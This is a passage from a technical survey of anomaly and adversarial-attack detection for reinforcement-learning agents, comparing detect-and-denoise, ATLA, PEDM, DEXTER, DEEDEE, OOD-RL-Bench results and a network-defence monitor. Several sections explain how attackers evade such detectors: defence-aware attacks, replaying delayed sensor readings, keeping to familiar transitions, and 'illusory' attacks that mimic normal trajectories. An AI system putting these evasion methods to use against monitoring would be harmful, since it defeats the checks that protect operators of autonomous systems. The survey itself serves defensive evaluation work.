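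How well a repair network works depends heavily on how it is trained. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) tested an autoencoder trained only to reproduce clean observations of a simulated highway. FGSM cut the driving agent's average reward from 30.63 to 5.87, and passing every observation through the autoencoder raised it only to 6.94. This may be partly because the autoencoder encoded each observation's 25 numbers as 64, so it did not have to discard anything and could have learned to copy the perturbation too. Averaging its output with those of two other simple repairs raised the reward to 18.38, again against an attacker who ignored the defence.

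### Comparison with agents that practised under attack

The main alternative is to train the policy under attack. In ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), Zhang, Chen and colleagues alternate between training the attacker against the current agent and training the agent against the current attacker. Their strongest agents also have memory and are penalised for actions that change sharply with the observation. This training takes 5 to 10 million steps, which is acceptable in a simulator but dangerous for a real robot.

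The next table gives the average reward over the four attacks, followed by the lowest.

| Robot | ATLA | Detect-and-denoise, TD3 | Detect-and-denoise, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,192 / 1,761 | 2,912 / 2,219 | 3,001 / 2,615 |
| Walker2d | 1,988 / 1,430 | 4,411 / 4,005 | 2,414 / 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,104 / 4,617 | 8,607 / 8,174 | 4,644 / 3,765 |
| Ant | 4,310 / 3,765 | 3,298 / 2,137 | 4,129 / 1,042 |
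| Humanoid | 3,311 / 2,719 | 4,786 / 4,042 | 2,999 / 1,695 |

Detect-and-denoise had the higher average in six of the ten comparisons and the higher minimum in five. Most of its wins came from the TD3 agents, some of which were better to begin with. Without any attack, the HalfCheetah-TD3 agent earned 9,790 before the defence was added, while the ATLA agent earned 6,294. ATLA agents train with PPO, so the PPO column is the fairer comparison. In that column, ATLA had the higher minimum on every robot except Hopper. ATLA's advantage was largest on Ant, where its minimum was more than three times as high.

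The Walker2d comparison also seems to have put ATLA at a disadvantage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained and tested their Walker2d agent with a budget of 0.05 and reported a worst reward of 3,239. Xiong and colleagues attacked with a budget of 0.1 and reported 1,430. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, where the budgets matched, their worst results for ATLA were within 4% of the original ones, so Xiong and colleagues probably reused the Walker2d agent that had been trained with a budget of 0.05.

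The attackers also knew more about ATLA. Its defence is part of the policy, so attacking the policy also attacks the defence. The attackers in the detect-and-denoise columns ignored both the detector and the denoiser.

In normal operation, detect-and-denoise did better than ATLA in nine of the ten comparisons, and on Hopper-PPO the two were practically equal (3,201 and 3,220). This is an advantage if attacks are rare. But adversarial training has also improved since ATLA. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) replaced ATLA's attacker with a more efficient one and generally produced more robust agents, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) continues this line of work.

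### When knowing the defence makes the attacker worse

Xiong and colleagues then gave the attackers access to the detector and the denoiser. The attacks targeted the policy and denoiser together, and all except the optimal attack were also designed to lower the reconstruction error. Xiong and colleagues report the percentage change in reward relative to the unaware attack. The rewards in the last column of the table are calculated from those percentages, so they are approximate.

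| Agent and attack | Defended, no attack | Unaware attacker | Change | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-TD3, opposite | 5,804 | 3,516 | −28% | 2,530 |
| Ant-PPO, opposite | 5,538 | 5,404 | −24% | 4,110 |
| HalfCheetah-PPO, opposite | 7,634 | 6,115 | −23% | 4,710 |
| Walker2d-TD3, opposite | 4,712 | 4,005 | +19% | 4,770 |
| Ant-PPO, Q-function | 5,538 | 1,042 | +40% | 1,460 |
| Hopper-TD3, opposite | 3,506 | 2,219 | +63% | 3,620 |

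The agent lost at most 28%, but this may be weaker evidence for the defence than it appears, because the agent earned more against the aware attacker in 23 of the 40 combinations. For Walker2d-TD3, the reward was about 4,770 under all four aware attacks, slightly above the reward without an attack.

An attacker who learns about a defence can still send the same false observations as an attacker who does not know about it. An optimal aware attack therefore does at least as much damage as the unaware one, and the agent's reward cannot rise except by chance. The 63% gain in reward suggests that the aware attacks were poorly optimised, since the experimenters already had a more damaging attack for that agent.

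Chance could explain the small gains but is very unlikely to explain a gain of 63%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that the reward of an ATLA agent on Walker2d had a standard deviation of about 900 across episodes. An average over 100 episodes would therefore have a standard error of about 90, or a few percent of the reward.

In this experiment, an alarm only switches on the denoiser, and the unaware attacker's results already include the denoiser's effect. The fallback argument would be weaker if an alarm brought in a human operator, because the unaware attack would then end quickly and an attacker might prefer to do less damage and stay hidden.

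*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists this pattern among the signs of a faulty evaluation and recommends checking that attacks designed for a defence outperform all others. In the original tests of Sabre, a defence for image classifiers, an attack with 100 steps similarly succeeded less often than one with a single step. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) showed that fixing one line of code was enough to break Sabre.

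A more cautious evaluation uses the lower of the aware and unaware rewards for each agent and attack. This reduces the worst result for Ant-TD3 from 2,137 to about 1,770 and for Walker2d-PPO from 1,393 to about 1,170. The comparison with ATLA is still six of ten on average reward and five of ten on the minimum, so the aware attacks that were tried don't change that result, though a better attack might.

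### Randomness, competing aims or a weak search?

Xiong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains. The detector and denoiser draw their codes at random, so the attacker cannot know exactly how they will respond. The attacker also has to fool the policy and the detector at once, which is harder than fooling either alone.

Both difficulties are real, but neither explains why the attacker should do worse than before. An attacker who finds the second aim too difficult can drop it, and the unaware attackers also faced randomness but did more damage.

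Combining the two aims may have weakened the attacks. According to the paper's main text, the opposite, Q-function and enchanting attacks look for an observation that does harm *after* the denoiser has processed it, while also trying to avoid triggering the detector. But if the detector isn't triggered, the denoiser doesn't run, and the policy receives the raw false observation, whose effect on the policy the attacker never optimised. A better attacker would either keep the reconstruction error below the threshold and attack the policy directly, or accept the alarm and attack the policy through the denoiser. An attack that partly does both could easily end up harmless, as the Walker2d-TD3 results suggest.

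The reconstruction term is also awkward to minimise. It equals the largest error in any coordinate, so its gradient usually involves only that coordinate. On Humanoid, whose observations have 376 coordinates, the search may keep reducing one error only for another to become the largest. As with the curvature score, the attacker could instead penalise all the errors large enough to trigger an alarm at once. An attacker can also use reconstruction error to improve an attack. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the gradient of an autoencoder's reconstruction error to make false images more realistic.

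The optimal attack avoids most of these problems because it learns by trial and error with the defence in place. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a broad class of such attack problems are ordinary decision processes, which standard reinforcement learning can solve. The attacker can treat a detector and denoiser with a memory as part of its environment. Yet the aware version of the optimal attack left five of the ten agents better off, by up to 17%. Training is noisy, and the search may have been too small. By comparison, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained 100 to 200 attackers against each agent and reported the most damaging one.

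The simplest further test would start each aware search from the false observation that the unaware attacker found, and keep a change only if it lowers the agent's reward over repeated runs. This design rules out the impossible gains. If the reward then falls well below the unaware level, the original search was inadequate. If the reward stays near that level even after the experimenters double the number of search steps and try several starting points, there is stronger evidence that the defence works.

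Another test would remove the randomness by using the mean of each code instead of a random draw. Attacks that still fail against this fixed system must be failing for some other reason. If the attacks succeed, the experimenters can restore the randomness and have the attacker average the gradient over many draws, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends for randomised defences. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that a standard set of attacks did much worse against randomised image classifiers than attacks designed to average over the randomness. If well-averaged attacks still failed against the randomised defence, randomness would be a credible explanation for its strength.

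The experimenters could test the effect of competing aims by varying the weight on the reconstruction error, starting from zero, and reporting the miss rate alongside the reward at each setting. The published results for the aware attacks give only the change in reward, so readers can't tell whether the Ant-TD3 agent lost 28% because the detector missed false observations or because the denoiser repaired them badly. A designer would need to know the cause to fix it.

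## Predicting the next observation: dynamics models and time-series detectors

A dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action the agent has just chosen, whereas the detector of Xiong and colleagues rebuilds an observation that has already arrived. If a motor pushes a robot's leg forward, the next observation should show the leg further forward. A large difference between the predicted and actual observations suggests that something is wrong.

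*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used detector of this kind, the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM). Haider and colleagues designed it to detect changes in how the environment behaves, such as a heavier robot or a motor that pulls too hard. They regarded noisy sensors as a separate and better understood problem, so they did not design PEDM for observation attacks.

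### An ensemble of dynamics models

To train PEDM, the designer records the agent in normal operation (50 episodes in these tests) and fits five neural networks to the transitions. Each network takes the current state and action and outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every coordinate of the next state. For one coordinate, training minimises

½ log σ² + (s − μ)² / 2σ²

where s is the value that actually followed. A network can't lower this loss by predicting a huge variance everywhere, because the first term grows with the variance. It learns to predict a small variance where the next state is predictable and a large one where it is not.

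The five networks start from different random weights, and each trains on its own random resample of the recordings. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones. The ensemble can therefore represent randomness in the environment through the variances and a lack of data through the differences between networks.

At run time, PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network's prediction, or 1,000 in total. The score is the error of the sample closest to the state that the agent actually observes:

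h = min (1/d) Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)²

Here ŝ is a sample, s is the observed next state, d is the number of coordinates, and the minimum is over all 1,000 samples. Haider and colleagues also tried the mean, median and maximum, but the minimum worked best, since one good prediction is enough to explain a transition.

Suppose the state has a single coordinate, and all five networks predict a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2). If the observed value is 2.1, many of the samples lie within 0.01 of it, so the score is almost zero. An observed value of 3.0 is five standard deviations from the mean. The highest of 1,000 samples is typically about 2.65, so the score is about 0.35², or 0.12. With a threshold of 0.01, PEDM accepts the first value and flags the second.

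Whether PEDM accepts an observation depends on the predicted variance as well as the mean. If the variance were 0.25, the value 3.0 would be only two standard deviations from the mean, so some sample would almost certainly land within 0.02 of 3.0 and PEDM would accept the value.

The example also shows a weakness of taking the minimum. With the original variance of 0.04, a value of 2.6 or more should occur only about once in 740 normal steps. But one of the 1,000 samples would almost always lie within 0.1 of 2.6, so the score would stay below the threshold. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum approaches zero, even for anomalies, as the number of samples grows. They didn't see this in their tests, where the states had between 5 and 23 coordinates and a single sample was unlikely to match all of them.

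### Faults in four simulated tasks

The tests used CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), HalfCheetah (a running robot) and two robot-arm tasks, Pusher and Reacher. At a random moment in each episode, the experimenters changed the robot's mass, scaled the agent's actions, added an offset or random noise to them, or applied a constant force to one part of the robot. The fault lasted until the episode ended. Minor faults changed the original values by 1% and severe ones by up to 100%. The constant force had weak and strong versions.

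The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the five types of fault. The nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance from each transition to the most similar recorded ones. The detector in the last column uses PEDM's networks but scores only the spread of their samples and does not use the observed next state.

| Task | PEDM, minor faults | PEDM, severe faults | Nearest neighbour, severe faults | Spread of predictions, severe faults |
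|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Pusher | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Reacher | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

PEDM's advantage was largest on CartPole, where severe faults reduced the reward by only 2% because the agent compensated for them. The pole stayed upright, so the states looked ordinary, but the actions no longer had their usual effects. On HalfCheetah, the much simpler nearest-neighbour method did as well as PEDM.

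PEDM hardly detected the minor faults at all. Haider and colleagues consider this acceptable, because these faults changed the reward by 1% at most.

They also tested PEDM on sensor faults in the seven tasks of an earlier benchmark by Danesh and Fern. For random noise, the AUROC was at least 0.99 in every task. For sensor drift, where the error builds up slowly, it ranged from 0.57 on CartPole to 1.00 on Acrobot.

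The results on drift are probably poor because the model starts each prediction from an observation that has already drifted. If a position sensor reads 0.50 too high at one step and 0.51 too high at the next, the prediction for the second step is also about 0.50 too high, so only the remaining 0.01 counts as an error. An attacker could mislead an agent gradually in the same way.

### Reading uncertainty from the agent's own network

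A detector can also work without a dynamics model by measuring how uncertain the agent's own policy or value network is. This assumes that the network's outputs vary more on unfamiliar input. Sedlmeier and colleagues used this idea in an early detector for reinforcement learning, and *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared three ways of measuring the variation.

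*Monte Carlo dropout* runs a network repeatedly with random activations switched off and measures the spread of the outputs. The image detector that Carlini and Wagner found hardest to evade also works this way. *DropConnect* switches off random weights instead. An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different starting weights, and the score measures how much their outputs differ. For example, five networks might estimate the value of moving left as 49, 50, 50, 50 and 51 in a familiar state, but as 20, 31, 48, 75 and 90 in an unfamiliar one. The standard deviation rises from 0.6 to about 26.

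The benchmark changes physical quantities such as gravity and the length of a pole in two tasks, CartPole and Pendulum, and corrupts the images in Pong. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested the detectors only on versions in which the trained agent failed. When they made the CartPole pole four times its normal length, the ensemble's AUROC averaged 0.88 over five trials. Under eight times normal gravity, DropConnect's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.99 depending on the trial. In Pendulum, none of the methods averaged more than 0.69 on any version. (The paper's main results list the best trial for each method, which makes all three look more dependable than they were.)

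In Pong, the ensemble scored 0.91 on blurred images and 0.83 on images with heavy random noise. That noise had a standard deviation of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tekgul and colleagues made a Pong agent lose every point with changes of only 0.01, so these results give little reason to expect the ensemble to detect attacks this small.

Uncertainty has the practical advantage of being available before the agent acts, whereas PEDM has to wait for the next observation. But uncertainty can be low even when the networks' predictions are wrong. Haider and colleagues suspect that this is why the spread of PEDM's predictions was a poor anomaly score. Networks trained on the same data often made the same mistake on an anomalous state, so their predictions were close together despite being wrong.

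An attacker can look for such mistakes deliberately, as Carlini and Wagner did when they evaded the dropout detector for images.

### Noise that is correlated over time

PEDM scores each transition separately. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that this makes it unsuitable for disturbances that persist, like a smudge on a lens. They tested the argument with noise generated by the rule

yₜ = φ yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

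where εₜ is fresh random noise and φ determines how much of the previous value carries over. With φ = 0, each value is independent of the last. With φ = 0.95, the noise stays high or low for many steps. A second version links each value to the one two steps earlier.

The agents in these tests had trained with independent noise, so noise alone was normal. At a random moment, the noise became correlated, but its size stayed the same. A detector therefore had to recognise the change in the noise's pattern.

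In the simplest test, the true state never changes and the agent observes only the noise. PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 for one-step correlation and 0.50 for two-step correlation, no better than chance. This is expected, because in normal operation the current noise doesn't help predict the next value. A dynamics model can do no better than predict the average every time.

Suppose that average is 0, and five successive normal observations are 0.9, −1.1, 0.3, −0.7 and 1.0. After the change, the observations might be 0.9, 1.1, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.3. Their distances from the prediction are the same five numbers in a different order, so the second sequence looks as normal as the first when each step is judged separately. The pattern of signs reveals the change, because all the values are now positive. For independent noise, the chance of ten values in a row sharing a sign is 1 in 512.

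A CUSUM on PEDM's scores doesn't solve the problem, because it adds up excesses and these scores have none on average. When Nasvytis and colleagues tried it, the average detection time was 200 steps, the full length of the episode.

### DEXTER: features of a window

DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations) is a detector that analyses the last ten observations together. It treats each coordinate as a separate time series and computes hundreds of features of the window, such as the median, the number of peaks, the frequency content and the correlation between values one or more steps apart. Its designers chose a broad, ready-made collection of features to avoid tailoring the detector to one kind of anomaly.

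An *isolation forest*, a set of random decision trees built from normal data, then scores the features. Each tree repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a randomly chosen feature until the points are separated from one another. A point far from the others tends to end up alone after fewer splits, so a shorter average path through the trees gives a higher anomaly score. DEXTER uses one forest for each coordinate and averages their scores.

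DEXTER+C applies a CUSUM to this average. The table shows selected results, including some on the faults that Haider and colleagues used. A detection time close to 200 means the detector hardly ever raised an alarm before the episode ended.

| Change | AUROC, DEXTER | AUROC, PEDM | Steps to alarm, DEXTER+C | Steps to alarm, PEDM + CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only, one-step correlation | 0.89 | 0.51 | 19.8 | 200.0 |
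| CartPole, medium observation noise, one-step | 0.89 | 0.60 | 13.1 | 133.0 |
| Reacher, medium observation noise, two-step | 0.63 | 0.51 | 197.1 | 193.6 |
| Reacher, strong noise in the true state, one-step | 0.55 | 0.51 | 198.7 | 195.8 |
| CartPole, minor action noise | 0.75 | 0.66 | 42.1 | 76.3 |
| CartPole, severe action noise | 0.55 | 0.98 | 69.4 | 1.7 |
| Reacher, severe constant force | 0.69 | 0.98 | 55.2 | 200.8 |

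DEXTER had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 17 of 18 tests with correlated noise in the observations, and in 11 of 12 with correlated noise in the true state. It still did poorly in several Reacher tests. PEDM was usually far better on severe faults, since a fault that disrupts the next transition can be detected without a window of observations. DEXTER also ignores the agent's actions, so it can't check whether they had their usual effects. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both detectors together.

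The last row of the table shows that a detector with a high AUROC can still fail to raise alarms. PEDM ranked almost all the faulty transitions above the normal ones, but its alarm almost never went off, possibly because prediction errors are higher at the start of a normal episode, as the arm moves into position. The CUSUM would then peak early in the calibration episodes and make the threshold too high for the rest of the episode.

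Oddly, among the older faults, DEXTER detected minor ones better than severe ones in nine of ten comparisons. A longer window may help with faint anomalies, but that doesn't explain why DEXTER did worse on larger faults. The minor faults barely affected the agent, so it is unclear what DEXTER was detecting.

### Two features instead of 794

The next detector produced similar results at much lower cost. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept DEXTER's windows and isolation forests but replaced its 794 features per coordinate with two. The first is the mean of the window. The second measures how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones:

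k = s · exp(−D/σ²), with D = Σᵢ (x_last − xᵢ)²

The sum covers the other values in the window, and s and σ are settings. With s = 1.5, σ² = 4 and a latest value of 1.0, earlier values of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 give D = 0.02 and k = 1.49, while earlier values of −1.0, 0.5 and −0.8 give D = 7.49 and k = 0.23.

With correlated noise in the observations, DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in six of twelve tests and tied in one, averaging 0.86 against DEXTER's 0.81. With noise in the true state, DEEDEE scored higher in ten of twelve tests, averaging 0.79 against 0.70. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

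Aljaafari and colleagues call it an open question why DEEDEE detects correlated noise when neither feature measures correlation explicitly. A calculation suggests that both measure it indirectly. In a window of ten values of pure noise with variance v, the expected value of D is 18v if the values are independent. If φ = 0.95, the latest value resembles its neighbours and the expected value falls to about 4v. The variance of the window's mean rises from 0.1v to about 0.85v, because correlated values don't largely cancel out as independent ones do.

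DEEDEE was much worse than PEDM at detecting the older faults that had an immediate effect. PEDM's AUROC was at least 0.95 for four of the five severe faults in Reacher, while DEEDEE's was between 0.65 and 0.72.

In Pusher, DEEDEE's AUROC was 0.84 for both minor and severe action noise, and it also did not change with severity for an offset or a constant force. A detector that responds to the fault should have a higher AUROC when the fault is severe. These tests compare the steps after the fault with earlier steps of the same episodes, so a score that just rises over the episode will also achieve a high AUROC.

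### OOD-RL-Bench and scores that rise by themselves

The benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) removes this effect by pairing every episode that has an anomaly with a normal episode run from the same random seed. It compares each score after the anomaly begins with the normal episode's score at the same step. This gives the *matched-time* AUROC. The benchmark also applies the usual before-and-after comparison to episodes without an anomaly, where a detector should score about 0.5.

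One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, scored 0.81 on these uneventful episodes. Its AUROC on the anomalies was 0.90 by the usual method but only 0.54 by the matched-time method, so nearly all its apparent success came from the passage of time. PEDM's AUROC fell much less, from 0.94 to 0.87.

The published results come from a single agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Each episode lasts up to 500 steps, and the anomaly begins after a third of them. The table lists the nine anomalies and the best of eight detectors for each. The delay is the average number of steps from the start of the anomaly to the first alarm. An episode with no alarm counts as 334 steps.

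| Anomaly | Best detector | Matched-time AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the observations | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Observations up to ten steps old | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
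| Engine command that sticks | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Movements scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Movements scaled only after one action | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Scaling that grows gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

PEDM had the highest average AUROC (0.874), followed by the time-series detector (0.839), the density estimate (0.730), disagreement between dynamics models (0.720), an autoencoder (0.705), the Mahalanobis distance (0.649), the trajectory-divergence detector (0.539) and a CUSUM on the observations (0.495). The low score for disagreement fits Haider and colleagues' finding that the spread of the models' predictions is a worse signal than prediction error.

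Mittag and colleagues also report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous steps. Even for PEDM, it averaged 38%.

The delayed observations are the anomaly most relevant to security. Each one is a genuine recording of the same spacecraft a moment earlier, so it looks normal on its own. An attacker who can record and replay a sensor's output could create this anomaly without computing any perturbation. The best detector's AUROC on delayed observations was below 0.7.

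### How soon the alarm comes

PEDM had the best average ranking but the slowest alarms, with an average delay of 272 steps out of a possible 334, compared with 49 for the time-series detector. PEDM was slow because Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score in held-out normal data, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile.

Haider and colleagues had already found this rule unreliable. On HalfCheetah, where the held-out episodes were five to seven times as long as in the other tasks, using the maximum as the threshold gave an F1 score of 0.60, while using the mean gave 0.83. Collecting more normal data makes an extreme score more likely, which raises the threshold and makes the detector less sensitive.

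The follow-up study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), set nearly all thresholds at the 95th percentile of normal scores. PEDM's average delay was then 12.5 steps. The follow-up averaged over fewer types of anomaly, but that can't explain the whole difference, because in the first study PEDM's shortest average delay for any type of anomaly was 115 steps.

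At this threshold, a detector raises about 50 false alarms in a normal episode of 1,000 steps. A detector that ignored its input and flagged 5% of steps at random would have an average delay of 19 steps, not much longer than PEDM's. A short delay is therefore impressive only if false alarms are also rare.

The follow-up covers 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. Its main comparison uses the four anomalies that the experimenters could adjust reliably in every environment: random noise, readings set to zero, a sudden shift and a stuck actuator. PEDM's AUROC was 0.917 and DEXTER's was 0.905, so DEXTER's large advantage over PEDM disappeared. This is unsurprising, because none of the four anomalies is the correlated noise that DEXTER was built to find. DEXTER took between 4 and 117 milliseconds to score one transition, depending on the environment, and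 the slowest scoring could not keep up with an agent that acts every 67 milliseconds.

A new detector called ACTI had the highest score, 0.958. It uses one model to predict the next state and another to infer the previous one. A version with only the forward model had practically the same AUROC and raised its alarms about two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it. Most of the measured gain came from averaging the anomaly scores over the last 20 steps. For anomalies of medium strength, this raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

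Comparing each score with the normal scores at the same step of the episode gave a smaller gain. This works for tasks that always begin in much the same way, but a car or warehouse robot that runs all day has no common starting point.

The follow-up also repeated the check on episodes without anomalies, and eight of the 15 detectors, including PEDM and ACTI, appeared to find anomalies in them. DEXTER passed, but the six environments tested did not include CartPole, Reacher or Pusher, so DEXTER's odd results on minor faults remain unexplained.

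### Faults don't choose their targets

None of these tests included an attacker. Haider and colleagues used mechanical and sensor faults, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro changed physical quantities and corrupted images, and both studies by Mittag and colleagues used faults and drift. Nasvytis and colleagues added correlated noise and mention adversarial attacks as a reason to detect it, but didn't test any. Aljaafari and colleagues reused their tests.

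Larger faults usually do more harm. Haider and colleagues rely on this when they accept that PEDM misses minor faults, and they consider only cases where the reward falls as the disturbance grows. Attacks can break this pattern, because a crafted change can do more damage than much larger random noise, as Kos and Song found in Pong. A dynamics model may not distinguish such an attack from a minor fault, for which PEDM's AUROC was close to 0.5, even though the attack does as much harm as a severe fault.

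The attack may become visible later, once it has driven the robot into unfamiliar states. By then the robot may be falling, and an attacker who can alter every observation can keep hiding the true state.

A benchmark also averages over disturbances that no attacker chose, whereas an attacker needs only one that does harm and escapes detection. PEDM treats an observation as normal if any of its 1,000 samples is close to it. In the earlier example, if the true value were 3.0, an attacker with a large enough perturbation budget could show the agent the predicted value of 2.0, and the score would be almost zero. PEDM later failed when tested against attacks that keep the observed trajectory statistically normal.

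A good benchmark score is still evidence that a detector can catch faults, as well as careless attackers whose changes are large compared with the model's normal errors. A bad score is also evidence about security. If a detector can't tell when observations are a few steps old, an attacker can evade it by replaying them, without knowing anything about the detector.

### An adversary in a simulated computer network

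*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2025) tests a detector in the presence of an adversary. The agent defends a network of 13 machines in the CybORG simulator. At each step it can, for example, analyse a machine, set up a decoy, remove malicious files or restore a machine to a safe state. The attacker starts with access to one user's machine and tries to reach and disrupt a critical server.

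The attacker has three strategies. In *Meander*, it takes over all the machines in one part of the network before moving on to the next. In *B_line*, it already has the network layout and goes straight to the server. In the third, it starts with Meander and switches to B_line at a random moment.

Because the states and actions are discrete, the dynamics model can be little more than a table of how often each transition occurred. The experimenters recorded 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each basic strategy, or about a million transitions per strategy. The monitor flags any transition whose probability in these recordings is no higher than a threshold ρ. The next table shows how many of 1,000 new episodes contained at least one flagged transition when the attacker kept to the recorded strategy, so every flagged episode is a false alarm.

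| Threshold ρ | Meander | B_line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With ρ = 0, the monitor flags only transitions that never occurred in the recordings, and it raises false alarms in 1.5% of episodes for Meander and 0.1% for B_line. The next threshold is already too high to use. If the probabilities are shares of all recorded transitions, the monitor then flags any transition recorded fewer than about ten times, and nearly every episode contains one.

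Samaddar and colleagues report that, with ρ = 0, the monitor raised an alarm on the next step after the attacker switched from Meander to B_line. They give no miss rate for these switches. As a contingency, the agent restored the affected machine and then changed to a policy trained against B_line, after which the monitor flagged at most two transitions per episode. When the agent changed policy without first restoring the machine, the network continued into states that the monitor had never recorded. When the agent had no policy or recordings for B_line, the monitor still detected the switch promptly but flagged many more transitions afterwards.

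This is a practical use of anomaly detection, because the defender learns from the alarm that its current policy no longer fits the attacker. But the attacker changes the network itself and does not falsify what the agent observes, so this is not an observation attack. The attacker also follows a fixed script and does not try to avoid the monitor.

The monitor treats Meander's attacks as normal operation, so it raises an alarm only when an attack is unfamiliar, regardless of how much damage the attack does. Meander behaves partly at random, so the recordings of its attacks contain a wide variety of transitions. An attacker who knew about the monitor could search these transitions for a faster route to the server, and every step of that route would pass as normal.

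## Attacks that keep the observed trajectory statistically normal

An attacker can evade Samaddar and colleagues' network monitor by keeping to familiar transitions. An observation attacker can go further and imitate a whole trajectory, showing the agent a sequence of observations that could just as well have come from normal operation. If the imitation is good enough, no detector that uses only this sequence can find the attack.

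### The limit on every detector

Let P be the distribution of trajectories in normal operation, and let Q be the distribution of trajectories the agent observes under attack. Any detector, however complex, raises an alarm on some set R of possible trajectories. Its false positive rate per episode is P(R), and its true positive rate is Q(R). If P and Q are the same distribution, these rates are equal for every R, so a larger network or a different anomaly score wouldn't help. A detector that flags 3% of normal episodes will also flag 3% of attacked ones, which is no better than flagging 3% of all episodes at random.

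*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) calls an attack a *perfect illusory attack* if the observed trajectories have the same distribution with and without it. An attack is *ε-illusory* if the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most ε. (This ε is not the perturbation budget, which other papers also call ε.) Neither definition limits how far a single observation may be from the truth, so an attacker can show something completely false, provided that the sequence as a whole looks ordinary. Conventional attacks change each observation only a little, but they may make a cart, for example, appear to jump sideways from one frame to the next.

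Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts ε into a limit on detection:

|true positive rate − false positive rate| ≤ √(ε/2)

For ε = 0.02, the rates at which a detector flags normal and attacked episodes differ by at most √0.01 = 0.1. A detector that flags 3% of normal episodes therefore flags at most 13% of attacked ones.

At low false positive rates, even this limit overstates how well the detector can do. An alarm is either on or off, and computing it from the trajectory can't increase the divergence. The divergence between an alarm that goes off 3% of the time and one that goes off at the true positive rate is therefore also at most 0.02, so the true positive rate is below about 7% or 8%, depending on the direction in which one measures the divergence. For an ε of 2 or more, Pinsker's inequality gives no information, because two rates can't differ by more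 than 1.

The limit applies to a single episode. Divergences add up over independent episodes, so if a defender analyses 50 episodes together, the total divergence can reach 1 and the limit on the difference between the rates rises to 0.71. Only a perfect illusory attack stays hidden however much data the defender collects.

### An attack on a task with two states

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small task that starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3. The agent has to choose the action that suits the state. The paper's returns can be reproduced with rewards of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B and 0 for any mistake. Without an attack, the agent earns 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1 on average.

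The most damaging attack always shows the agent the wrong state, so the agent earns nothing. But the agent observes A in two thirds of the episodes instead of one third. The divergence between the attacked and normal observations is (2/3) ln 2 + (1/3) ln(1/2), or about 0.23. (The paper gives about 0.11, which doesn't match these frequencies.) Anyone who counts observations over enough episodes will notice the change.

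A perfect illusory attack has to show A exactly one third of the time. The best way to do so is to lie whenever the true state is A, and to lie in half of the episodes in which it is B:

| True state | Observed state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | B | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent still observes A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, so the attack is undetectable, but the agent's average return falls from 1 to 1/6. An attacker that didn't need to stay undetectable could reduce the return to 0.

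An attacker willing to accept a divergence of 0.02 could show A in about 43% of episodes, which would reduce the return further, to about 0.12. With one episode, the best possible detector would raise an alarm whenever A appears. Its true and false positive rates would be 43% and 33%, a difference almost as large as Pinsker's inequality allows. Over 50 episodes, A would appear about 21 times instead of the usual 17, which would suggest an attack but could easily happen by chance.

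### When a perfect attack is possible

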